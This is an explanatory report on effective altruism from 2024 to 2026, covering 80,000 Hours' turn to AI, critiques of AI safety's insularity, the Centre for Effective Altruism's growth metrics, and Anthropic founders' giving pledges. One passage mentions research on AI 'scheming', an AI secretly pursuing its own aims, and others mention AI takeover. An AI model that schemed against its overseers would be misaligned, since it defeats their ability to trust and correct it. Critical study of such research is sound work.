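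Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours replied that an explicit focus would make the organisation's views clearer to its users, and that its definition of impact still included animals. A reader called untanglerfish wanted a public promise to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if AI failed a set test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong. Such a promise would have reassured members who care most about other causes, and it would have constrained the organisation little so far, since AI progress had not slowed by the end of 2026.

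### AI safety without the wider question

In an essay on the EA Forum, one long-standing member saw the decision as part of a "tidal wave". The member wrote that people who used to call themselves effective altruists now said only that they worked on AI safety, and that they treated effective altruism as something that had pointed them to the right problem but was no longer useful.

The essay opens with a fictionalised retreat held by a former effective altruism group that now has a neutral name. Three or four of the 25 guests are vegetarian or vegan, whereas the writer would have expected about 70% before 2023. After a talk on earning to give, guests ask questions that people new to effective altruism might ask, such as whether any charities work. This is weak evidence, since the retreat is partly invented and the 70% is only the writer's guess.

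The writer's main argument, which doesn't depend on the retreat, is that people took up AI safety as a means of doing good, and those who forget this can't decide which AI safety work matters. The term can cover preventing petty scams as well as preventing extinction. The writer thought members should regularly compare their projects with the suffering in factory farms, and asked whether a project on software developers' regulatory costs could seriously be defended in that comparison. The writer accepted that a neutral name can help build alliances, and didn't think the problem had become a crisis.

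A reader described three ways that seeking influence can replace an organisation's original aim. The organisation might keep gathering influence and never decide it was time to use it. It might hire well-connected outsiders who gradually change its values while its most committed staff leave. Or its members might want esteem, as most people do. Wanting esteem did little harm among effective altruists, who gave it to people for being frugal and principled and for reducing existential risk, but in Washington people earn it by working on whatever is in the news. The reader guessed that the desire for esteem was the most common of the three.

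If that guess is right, popularity can change an organisation even if no careerists join. Its existing members want esteem from a new audience and choose different work to get it, so the organisation would drift even if it screened recruits perfectly.

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours answered that people and organisations have always needed a more immediate target than "the good". This is true of every cause. A malaria charity can count the bednets it hands out without losing sight of the children it wants to protect. But AI safety workers have no trials to show when their target has stopped serving its purpose, so they have good reason to check more often than malaria workers do whether it still serves the wider good.

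### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill had noticed that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Some of his colleagues, especially those heavily involved in AI safety, were content to let effective altruism fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and giving. In October 2025 he proposed that the movement instead help the world through the arrival of AGI, including by working on questions that AI safety researchers mostly leave alone. These include whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, what character they should have, whether a few people could use AI to seize power, and who should govern space.

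Work on the older causes would continue. MacAskill suggested about 15% of members might work mainly on newer causes at first, and 30% or more later. He thought the newer causes needed people who would follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion and change their minds quickly. These causes also had almost none of the training programmes that supplied AI safety with recruits, a lack that work on AI takeover had shared in about 2014. He found the movement's public debate dull, partly because members had worried too much about their reputation since FTX, and he hoped new questions would revive it.

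MacAskill's proposal would bring back something like the old filter. Hardly anyone works on the moral status of AI systems for the money, so the people who work on it now are probably sincere. But he also wants organisations and fellowships for these subjects, and if he gets them they will eventually attract careerists too.

He conceded that his case is weak for anyone who thinks AI is very likely to take over, since preventing that would then matter more than everything else on his list. He also needs better evidence for his claim that people with an effective altruist outlook tend to do much more valuable AI safety work than others. He quotes a list of leading researchers with ties to the movement, but most of the field worked within the movement for about a decade, so most senior researchers would have such ties even if the outlook made no difference. Many of his other examples were confidential.

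### Two different groups of people

In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and other effective altruists and found that the two groups already differed. The figures below come from its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 250 | About 125 |
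| Men to women | About 2 to 1 | Almost 9 to 1 |
| Age of the majority | Over 30 | Under 30 |
| Involved for two years or more | About 65% | About 40% |
| Politically progressive | About 80% | About 55% |

On questions about moral values, effective altruists put more weight on compassion and the researchers put more on liberty. Both groups greatly overestimated how much their colleagues valued intelligence, and effective altruists also underestimated how much theirs valued hard work and getting on with people.

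The survey's most disputed result was that effective altruists found AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare, although they expected one another to rank AI first. In Rethink Priorities' larger surveys, the most engaged members leaned towards AI, and one of its researchers challenged the finding. AE Studio later changed its heading to describe a lack of agreement about longtermism rather than "lukewarm" views. The company's sampling probably explains part of the conflict, because it left people who did technical alignment work out of the effective altruist survey, which removed many of the members who cared most about AI.

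The sample of researchers has problems too. AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible response, and one respondent, who took part partly to raise money for a training programme, wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The same respondent found in the public data that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with 75% of those who had not. This may be because published researchers are more likely to work for AI companies, or because people who want a pause joined the field more recently.

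### The complaint from universities

Academics often find the field of AI safety off-putting. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that until recently her colleagues had regarded it with the suspicion people feel towards religious recruiters. When David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Language researchers complained that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models ignore academic conferences and then rediscover existing methods.

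Insularity can also distort results. Some researchers have compared recent studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They argue that in both cases a close-knit group expected a result and was too ready to see it. The researchers want stricter experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

Several readers of Transformer replied that the picture was out of date. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, pays for LinkedIn advertisements to reach people with no link to effective altruism. One reader said that most MATS trainees publish at a main conference, and that a £15 million British government grant programme had attracted so many academics that it could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. Another doubted that universities would look any better in a fair comparison.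 A third thought the field could not move fast without being insular. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the critics, saying the community rarely checks its assumptions carefully enough.

The rebuttals are convincing about recruitment. MATS's use of an academic mailing list and the 215 or more publications it counts over four years support them. They are less informative about who judges the work. A programme can recruit from many universities while its alumni still review one another's research and get grants from the same few funders. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

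### The complaint from campaigners

Other critics think the field includes too few ordinary people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from the spring of 2026, describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly White men. Alex McCoy, a political organiser, argued that the field could never match the AI industry's money and would lose unless it allied with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. People within the field had also seen the problem. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked about the community's mistakes, and their main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular.

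The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. He also expects a broad coalition to drop extinction as a concern, since the demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, which gives him some support.

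The risk of human extinction from AI became a public subject in autumn 2026. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could wipe out humanity. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention surged over the following days and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in the midterm elections, while the industry's best-known committee had raised nothing in the previous quarter.

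Some people outside effective altruism did listen to talk of extinction, despite the fear that nobody would. Leicht could still be right about coalitions, because people can believe that AI might kill everyone and still vote based on jobs.

Effective altruism benefited little from the public's change of mind. Officials in the Trump administration had begun attacking it by name to discredit calls for regulation, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complained that a movement that had paid for bednets was now known for saying AI would kill everybody, which many of its members don't believe, including many who work on AI safety. Some people who want to stop advanced AI don't want the movement's help. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*,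 called on humanists to take the lead.

### Ngo on power

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks outsiders have good reason to be wary. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to greatly increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favors people who share its worries when it hires and makes grants, and recruits students, some of them still at school. Ngo says this doesn't make anyone selfish. Nobody achieves much without some power, and AI companies seek a lot of it too.

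But outsiders can't see motives, and people who want power for its own sake also claim to have good reasons, so Ngo thinks it is sensible for outsiders to judge a plan partly by who would gain power from it. He explains several attacks on the community this way, including hostile press coverage of its billionaire donors and a movement in favour of freely available AI models. He expects these power struggles to get harder as AI becomes more important and people who are very good at winning them join in. He recommends work that informs the public or stops anyone from gaining too much power, and would rather see competent people in charge than people who already share the community's fears.

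One reader drew the opposite lesson and suggested that the community get better at winning. Ngo's comparison is also open to question, because he offers no measurements showing that AI safety groups seek power more than other campaigners do. Trade unions and churches also raise money, lobby and recruit young people, but they usually have large memberships, and politicians can see whom they represent. In 2024 the AI safety community represented perhaps a thousand people, who mostly knew one another, yet it sought influence over a technology that affects everybody.

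### Whether prestige has changed the work

A field can gain standing by winning respect for its hardest problem or by relabelling itself as something outsiders already respect. BlueDot's course may be an example of relabelling. According to the member who wrote about the retreat, the course's most digestible summary of AI's risks covered discrimination, copyright, working conditions, privacy, loneliness and faulty self-driving cars before anything catastrophic. The writer had met several impressive people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. These are one person's impressions, and a course may start with familiar harms to keep its students interested. But if graduates take AI safety jobs without having heard of the field's original problem, the meaning of "AI safety" has changed.

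Research has changed as well. In the 2025 count, organisations listed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had about 120 of the 620 active technical staff. Those listed under agent foundations, the mathematical work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to do, had eight. AE Studio found that researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about testing models for dangerous abilities, even though they generally didn't think current research was on course to solve alignment in time. The company suspected they preferred work with quick, measurable and "prestigious" results, but it promotes neglected approaches and so had an interest in saying this. A simpler explanation is that researchers can now examine powerful language models, which didn't exist in 2010.

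Interpretability also provides evidence for the other side. It had become so fashionable that Saphra and a colleague joked in 2024 about the free pizza, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed its popularity on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Yet in late 2025 Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability work. If it had cared only about esteem, it would have had little reason to cut research that many students wanted to do.

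Prestige has probably affected beginners more than established researchers. An applicant with a 3% chance of a fellowship has to propose what mentors and reviewers already like, while a senior researcher with a secure job can drop a fashionable subject. Coxon's resignation fits this pattern, because he left one of the field's most desirable employers over the danger that first drew people to the field. Garg has sorted the projects offered by four fellowships into research themes. Doing the same for each year since 2020 would be an easy way to get better evidence, because it would show whether the themes followed new findings about AI or the preferences of the people hiring.

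## The Centre for Effective Altruism returns to growth, 2025 and 2026

On 28 March 2025, eight days after 80,000 Hours said it would concentrate on AI, the Centre for Effective Altruism announced that it would try to grow the whole movement again, having deliberately set growth aside in 2024. Its plan for 2025 and 2026, *Stewardship*, made growth central to its effort to regain momentum after FTX. This expansion came with targets and published counts, unlike the boom of 2021 and 2022.

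### Why the Centre changed course

Zach Robinson became chief executive in February 2024, after a search in which the board had been open to quite different directions for the Centre. He kept it as one organisation under its old name, promoting effective altruism's general principles rather than specialising in AI. He also had to get its spending under control. Annual spending had risen from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while the staff had grown only from 24 to 34. In 2024 the Centre cut $5.9 million, largely from its conferences, and hired more than 20 people.

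Robinson's main reasons for recruiting again were that more people would use their careers and donations to do good, and that growth would show funders, organisers and the public that the movement had recovered. He also thought growth was feasible, because most of the Centre's programmes had shrunk only modestly even though nobody was pushing to expand them, and the Centre's unfinished data suggested that the movement was still larger than in 2021, before FTX's money arrived.

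He wrote that growth had long been at the core of the Centre's mission. This surprised a commenter who had read the Centre's publications very closely, and it is an odd description of an organisation that argued for slow growth in the years after 2015. Another commenter saw a conflict between growth and the Centre's emphasis on principles. Fewer people agree with a set of principles than care about one cause, and newcomers are easier to teach well when they arrive slowly. But the same commenter pointed out that AI safety was taking people away from the movement, so it would have to recruit faster just to stay healthy.

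Jessica McCurdy, who led the work on growth, had once been more sceptical about it, but she came to think that many suitable people had never heard of effective altruism. In a study of students at New York University, those sympathetic to the ideas outnumbered those who were also familiar with them by more than five to one. But it is easy to agree with an idea on a questionnaire, and only some of those students would ever change career or give away a tenth of their income.

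### How the Centre counts people

The Centre's engagement funnel sorts people into tiers by what they did in a calendar year. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) describes four tiers that the Centre measured in 2025.

The first tier is for people exploring effective altruism, who might read three or more pages of the introductory website, click a link in the newsletter, log in to the EA Forum or go to an online event. People who are actively involved do something more sustained, such as finishing a course, attending one of the regional conferences known as EAGx, or reading at least 20 Forum posts in a year and writing something there. The next tier, for people committing to impact, consists mostly of those who attend EA Global. The Centre knows that going to a conference isn't a commitment, but EA Global's entry requirements are close to what it has in mind for this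 tier.

The last tier is for people already making a significant contribution. To qualify, someone must have taken part in the Centre's programmes during the previous three years, and public LinkedIn data must show that they now hold a job the Centre considers high-impact. The tier does not yet count donors.

| Tier | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 47,000 | 58,000 | +23% |
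| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 | +25% |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 | +26% |
| Making a significant contribution | About 2,250 | About 2,700 | +20% |

The target for each tier was between 7.5% and 10%. Someone who attends EA Global also counts as involved and as exploring, so the tiers overlap. A person who attends EA Global one year and only clicks on a newsletter the next moves back down to exploring. For 2026 the Centre added a tier for people who have only heard of effective altruism and another for its leaders.

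### The results for 2025

| What people did | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed three or more pages of the introductory website | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Clicked a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Attended an online event | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| Attended an EA Summit, a short introductory conference | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
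| Attended an EAGx conference | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| Read 20 or more Forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| Finished an online course | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| Finished an introductory programme at a pilot university | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Attended EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Became or remained highly engaged at a pilot university | 36 | 84 | +133% |

The percentages here come from the counts, and several differ from those Li and colleagues give, such as their figure of 20% for the growth of EAGx. For some of the university groups, they seem to have divided one year's figure by the other's without subtracting the original 100%, so a programme that slightly more than doubled appears to have grown by 209%. The mistakes are in individual rows, and the tier totals are right to within rounding.

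EA Global's result is probably the most reliable. Another 649 people applied, were accepted and attended, and the London conference was the largest the Centre had held in person. The number of people exploring is much less reliable. The website accounts for most of that tier, and the Centre redesigned it during this period, so some of the increase could come from similar visitors viewing more pages. The Centre also doesn't know visitors' names, so it has to guess how many it has already counted as newsletter readers.

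Some programmes grew because the Centre ran more events. It held nine EA Summits in 2025, up from three in 2024, while average attendance fell from about 136 to about 122. Use of the Forum grew only slightly, but this followed two years of decline and came even though the Centre had more than halved the staff time it spent there.

Higher spending doesn't explain most of the growth. The Centre's spending rose by 0.4%, to $20.5 million, excluding two projects it took over during the year. The cost of programmes for people actively involved fell by 7%, and for those committing to impact it rose by 3%. The cost of attracting people who were only exploring rose by 24%, or by 59% with marketing and communications included. The cost per person exploring was therefore about the same as before without marketing and communications, and nearly 30% higher with them. The Centre says much of the marketing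 was meant to improve the movement's image rather than to enlarge it.

A single good year is also hard to interpret after two bad ones. If engagement had fallen by 10% in both 2023 and 2024, a 25% rise would have returned it almost exactly to its starting level. A reader asked for a longer series for this reason, and the Centre's public dashboard was a year out of date at the time. An earlier estimate also gives reason for caution. In October 2023 the Centre estimated that projects serving people midway through the funnel had grown by 68% over the previous year. The commenter who followed its publications thought in hindsight that this was far too optimistic, since conference attendance and Forum use had both fallen. A member of the growth team replied that the uncertainty had been wide and that the Centre no longer used the method.

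### Standards, and what the counts leave out

The Centre tried to grow without lowering its standards. It kept EA Global's entry requirements the same and found more attendees by moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails. Average satisfaction rose at all three EA Global events, and the cost per person fell. The Centre did not market its board of job openings and other opportunities because staff didn't think it was ready, but the number of people who clicked on three or more openings still rose from 504 to 1,273. It also put effort into a few promising universities that added very little to the totals. McCurdy asked local organisers not to copy the Centre's emphasis on growth, and advised them to advertise widely at the start of term and then concentrate on the people who took the ideas most seriously.

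If the applicants change, the mix of attendees can change even when the entry requirements stay the same. Attendees' satisfaction wouldn't reveal this, because someone who came to make contacts and made them would be very satisfied.

The number of people in high-impact jobs is the closest the Centre comes to measuring results, but it doesn't claim to have caused the increase. About 30% of the increase came from professionals who already had such jobs and took part in a programme for the first time. The data also stopped in November, when a supplier had problems, so the full-year figure is an extrapolation. The Centre thinks this tier also grew by about 20% in 2024, even though most of its programmes were shrinking, and explains this by saying that people take a few years to find such jobs. Another possible explanation is that more jobs were available. AI safety organisations nearly tripled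 their staff between 2022 and 2025, and if the Centre counts those positions as high-impact, the tier would have grown whether or not its programmes were effective.

Estimates of donations can depend heavily on what caused the giving. Giving What We Can first estimated that 203 pledges made at the Centre's events in 2024 would produce $9.8 million in lifetime donations. A year later, Robinson used an estimate of $15,000 in extra high-impact giving for each full pledge and a tenth of that for each trial pledge, which puts the total for the 2024 pledges at about $1.5 million.

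In *Growing requires growth*, published in 2026 as she was leaving the Centre, McCurdy says that she moved much of the groups team onto the push for growth and that support for local groups suffered. She still thinks it was the right decision. She also introduced "must-hit" targets, because some teams had treated their goals as optional or had none.

Sarah Cheng ran the team responsible for the EA Forum until 2026. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng describes being proud of meeting every growth goal for 2025, but also noticing that drama attracted the most activity and produced the worst discussions. The team could reject more low-quality posts, as LessWrong does. Fewer people would then post, at least at first, but Cheng would prefer a smaller and healthier Forum. By 2026 the Forum had the equivalent of about one and a half staff, down from five, and was no longer trying to grow.

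### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda had raised a similar concern when the strategy came out. He thought growth was probably good on balance, but he wouldn't have chosen it as the main way to strengthen the community. New people who know little about the ideas can lower morale as well as raise it, and older members may feel that the movement is drifting from what they cared about. If FTX had done much of the damage, he would have put more effort into improving governance, rebuilding trust and finding out what had gone wrong. Some people might see the focus on growth as a way to avoid those subjects.

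McCurdy answered that the Centre wanted moderate growth over several years, which included keeping existing members and helping them become more involved. She was fighting to stop anyone from lowering entry requirements to meet a target. She also pointed to a published account of lessons from Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent organisation, though she didn't claim this was enough.

Nanda replied that they probably disagreed very little about what to do, and that the word "growth" had misled him. One of McCurdy's colleagues offered the phrase "building sustainable momentum", which had been in the post. Nanda thought it was much better and said it wasn't what he had taken from the post at all. His first reading wasn't unreasonable, because the Centre went on to set targets for numbers of people and had no comparable targets for trust or governance.

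### Recruitment and the open question

Harri Besceli made the fullest case against the strategy in May 2026. Besceli had worked on the Centre's groups team from 2016 to 2021, then returned in 2025 to manage grants for community building and left in March 2026. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli (2026) argues that effective altruism is dying as a moral and intellectual project even though more people are taking part.

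Members often describe effective altruism as the question of how to do the most good, but Besceli thinks recruitment increasingly leads people to answers the recruiters have already chosen. Organisers usually have a good idea of which careers they want people to enter. If the real purpose is to find more staff for AI safety, Besceli thinks it would be more honest to recruit for AI safety directly.

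Tristan Katz, who is involved in community building in Switzerland, replied that the movement had always been about acting on its answers as well as looking for them. A science teacher, he argued, can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, encourage students to question the explanation and suggest that some of them become climate scientists. When another reader asked whether the movement's answers were as secure as those of cell biology, Katz suggested economics or conservation biology as a better comparison. A third reader thought even the comparison with economics or conservation biology was too generous to the arguments about AI catastrophe, which many economists reject.

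McCurdy accepted that it matters whether effective altruism remains a question, but argued that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours added that people who expect powerful AI soon have less time for debate, so some loss of openness is reasonable. Both are right that a movement that only debated would be of little use. But the less certain the answers are, the more it matters that newcomers feel free to reject them. That freedom depends partly on what the organisers gain when newcomers accept the answers.

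### Goodhart's law and the career adviser

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people start trying to improve it for its own sake. Schools judged on exam results, for example, may teach pupils to pass exams and little else. Besceli thinks something similar happened in effective altruism, and accepts some of the blame. From 2018 to 2021, Besceli managed the Centre's grants to local groups and decided on further funding mainly by looking at members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs.

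The same organisers often gave members individual career advice, so they had a financial reason to steer members towards jobs the Centre would recognise, whether or not those jobs suited the members. Besceli would be very wary of a university careers counsellor whose own job depended on which careers students chose. Besceli doesn't know how much harm the arrangement did, and only has the impression that funders still work this way.

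Suppose an organiser advises 20 students (the numbers here are invented). After an open conversation, 4 would take a job on the funder's list, but if the organiser pushes harder, 7 would. The funder would see a 75% improvement, even if the three extra students would have done more good elsewhere. The comparison with a science teacher also fails here, because a teacher's pay doesn't depend on how many pupils become climate scientists.

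An organiser in Lund, Sweden, replied that their group pursued many goals regardless of what would attract the most funding, and that most organisers were unusually principled. Principled people may resist the pressure for a long time, but funders who reward placements will tend to keep the organisers who resist it least. Richard Ngo worried that student groups judged by placements would end up supplying staff to Anthropic.

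McCurdy argued in defence that the Centre needs some way to know whether people are acting on the ideas, and that every measure has this weakness. The Centre had therefore written internal principles, the first of which puts real benefits ahead of numbers. That may help, but the pressure is about to increase. In 2025 the Centre only monitored how many people held high-impact jobs and put no resources into raising the number. For 2026 it set a target of 10% growth, and it wants career changes and similar contributions to be the main focus of more ambitious goals from 2027.

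One reader proposed that local members fund their own organisers, who would then have to please them. Another, a Quaker, described how Quakers pay administrators and leave the religious side to volunteers. A group that did the same could pay someone to book rooms and send emails while unpaid members gave the career advice. Member funding had already failed in London, according to the person who had tried to promote it, who said that donors were willing but the organisers had secure salaries from foundations and saw no reason to give them up.

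### Marks of belonging and members who drift away

Besceli also thinks it is hard to tell whether people understand the movement's principles or have just learned to look as if they do, because they can work for the right organisations, read the right books and use the right words either way. Someone who is committed to the principles but doubts the usual conclusions may seem less suitable for a job, feel less at home and eventually leave. Besceli thinks efforts to increase participation make this worse, because people who already agree with those conclusions are the easiest to attract.

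Grantmakers faced the same problem in 2022, except that here nobody has to be lying. A student who picks up the vocabulary to fit in may believe all of it. Besceli credits the Centre for some efforts to encourage dissent, such as contests for the best criticism of effective altruism. In the discussion, one member argued that effective altruists defer to their leaders and to received opinion less than environmentalists or academics do, and that an attack on one of the movement's standard methods could win hundreds of votes on the Forum. A scientist with nine years in physics and materials science disagreed, having seen effective altruists defer to bloggers who knew nothing about the subject.

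Besceli also cites experienced members' loss of interest as evidence of decline. None of the long-standing members Besceli knows belongs to a local group, and only a handful are active on the Forum. Besceli thinks this is because community building exists to move people into impressive jobs and has little to offer them afterwards. Besceli argues that the Centre should instead make something its most thoughtful members want to belong to, then expand from that group.

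Koehler, who has been involved for a long time, disagreed with this description. Koehler said that long-standing members may avoid the Forum, but they still work on important problems, donate, and spend a lot of time together discussing how to do good. Another reader said they no longer need organised events because they get enough effective altruism from colleagues, friends and shared offices, and the organisers are often younger and less experienced than they are. Katz was happy for community building to serve newcomers, as it had once served him.

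These replies make the members' absence look less like disillusionment, but they don't solve the problem for newcomers. If experienced members talk mainly in private, a student who comes to a public event will learn about the movement from people who joined only shortly before they did.

James Herbert, of the movement's Dutch organisation, cited the EA Survey, in which early members were less satisfied than recent ones but overall satisfaction was fairly stable. Another reader pointed out that the 2024 survey came too early to show any effect of the Centre's strategy. The Centre's push for growth in 2025 also can't have caused the problems described in some of Besceli's earlier evidence, such as a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called effective altruism an ideology.

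### Trust, image and the price of caution

In the strategy, Robinson had treated the damage from FTX largely as damage to the movement's image, and complained that critics had been allowed to define it. Besceli objects that the problem also lay within effective altruism. Its leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried, and members who then trusted those leaders less had good reason to. Better publicity can't restore that trust, so Besceli wants the Centre to prioritise openness, accountability and sound reasoning.

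Katz agreed with this criticism more than with any of the others, but didn't see what it had to do with community building. Shelby McIntyre, who had worked at the Centre for eight months, thought people eventually had to accept that there had been one bad actor and get on with their work. Félix Dorn, a communications professional, defended positive messages for newcomers, who want to know whether effective altruism can help them do good and don't yet care about its faults. Dorn is probably right about a first advertisement, but leaving out the faults is harder to justify once someone is considering a change of career.

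The evidence on public opinion gives Besceli some support. Research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 found that people who had heard of effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had the year before. The Centre didn't claim credit for this and had little basis for doing so, since it had only three of the seven communications staff it had planned to have by the end of 2025. If most outsiders who knew the movement already liked it, the more serious damage may have been among its own members. By November 2026, however, the movement had a new image problem. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

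The philosopher Richard Chappell welcomed Besceli's questions but was glad that the Centre was more confident. He agreed that growth is good only if the movement works well, but if it does, missing the chance to grow would be extremely bad. A movement that grows by 20% a year is about two and a half times its original size after five years, while one that grows by 5% is less than a third larger. If members do as much good as Chappell thinks, that difference means many more donations and careers. But if Besceli is right, the Centre would be enlarging a movement that no longer works.

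### Newcomers looking for work

Few people in these arguments claimed to have seen careerists arriving, but one regular at the movement's conferences did. In the discussion of *EA should do more to shape its public narrative*, someone warned that the biggest danger to effective altruism was becoming cool, because that would attract people who want money and status. The conference-goer replied that such people were already coming, and said that aid workers who had lost their jobs when the American government cut its foreign aid, and others who couldn't find work at large global health organisations, were treating effective altruism as a job market.

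This is one person's impression, unsupported by data. The commenter was also pleased about the aid workers, because they were usually very talented. People who have spent years fighting malaria and now need a salary come partly for a career, but most presumably care about malaria too. A global health charity might gain a lot from hiring them, but they would add less to a discussion about which cause matters most if they had already made up their minds.

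The person who gave the warning described the movement's effect as its size multiplied by its direction. On this model, a movement that doubles in size but becomes 60% less well directed does less good than before. A staff member at the Dutch organisation acknowledged the risk and proposed measuring it with regular surveys. These could ask members about their values, whether they follow the community's norms, how well they know one another and what they have done, and organisers could change course if the answers got worse. Someone from the EA Survey replied that its team had considered such questions but never prioritised them, and would include them if the movement's organisations asked. The surveys would be much more useful if the first one took place before most of the newcomers arrived.

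## The Anthropic fortune of 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Coefficient Giving, effective altruism's largest grantmaker, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. By then, members of the movement had been arguing for nearly a year about what so much money would do to it, and some had returned to the warnings of 2022.

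### What the donors have promised

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the third day of trading. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds about $1.35 billion to the value of their 80% pledge.

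The founders' pledges are separate from three other promises. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. About half of its 5,300 employees have joined a scheme for giving shares to charity. The company matches gifts from longer-serving staff three for one and gifts from newer staff one for one. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth $156 billion at $95 a share.

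| Share price | Founders' pledges | Fund, employees' pledges and match |
|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (first trade) | $151 billion | $183 billion |
| $97.17 (end of the first day) | $131 billion | $160 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $118 billion | $144 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $112 billion | $136 billion |
| $41.50 (half the offer price) | $56 billion | $68 billion |

Articles from early 2026 give much lower figures. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, using a valuation of $380 billion and an estimate that each founder owned 1.8% of the company. The valuation has since risen fourfold but the pledges only threefold, because the founders' stakes turned out to be smaller than estimated. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each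 holds about 240 million shares, which is less than 1.5% of the company.

The founders are not obliged to keep their pledges, which Anthropic's filing calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Some people with shares in AI companies have made more binding commitments. In the LessWrong discussion *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one commenter described a legally binding pledge to give half to charity, the most their employer would match.

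Charities will also have to wait. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders are restricted for up to a year from the listing, though they may be able to release some shares after about six months. A donor can then put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that brings an immediate tax deduction and lets the donor pick charities later, with no legal deadline.

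Much of the money will probably never reach effective altruist causes. Anthropic has said that the Public Benefit Fund might pay particular groups of people directly, including to help with AI's effects on workers. In November it promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. The Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. But even a small share of the money would transform the movement, since a tenth of the founders' $112 billion is more than Coefficient Giving has ever directed.

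### Whether to advertise the money

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in "The Third Wave of American Philanthropy" that the wealth of the leading AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Her forecast spread more widely among effective altruists than any other, and prominent members of the movement shared the article enthusiastically in May 2026.

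In *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?*, a post from the same month, one member asked whether this was wise. The writer accepted that the news would get out eventually and that the movement would need talented people to spend the money well, but doubted that announcing billions of dollars was a good way to find them. The post quoted *The Vultures Are Circling*, the 2022 warning about people who pretended to care to get grants. The collapse of FTX had perhaps made everyone forget that warning.

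A community builder replied that funders might lower their standards once they had more to spend, and that many more people would then apply for jobs and start projects. The community builder didn't think this was all bad, since someone who has spent little time on effective altruism can still run a good project. They also found the word "vultures" insulting to people who were sensibly looking for funding. But the community builder was just as alarmed about the effect on culture. They expected the movement to become less of a community and more of a network, and thought members might have to reconsider how much to trust one another.

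The money could never really have been kept quiet, because the founders' pledges are in a public filing and newspapers have printed the totals. Funders can still decide what an applicant has to show, and they have had more time to prepare than the Future Fund, which made hundreds of grants within five months of opening. Anthropic's employees were known to be rich on paper long before most of them could give anything away, so their advisers have had many months to hire staff and write rules.

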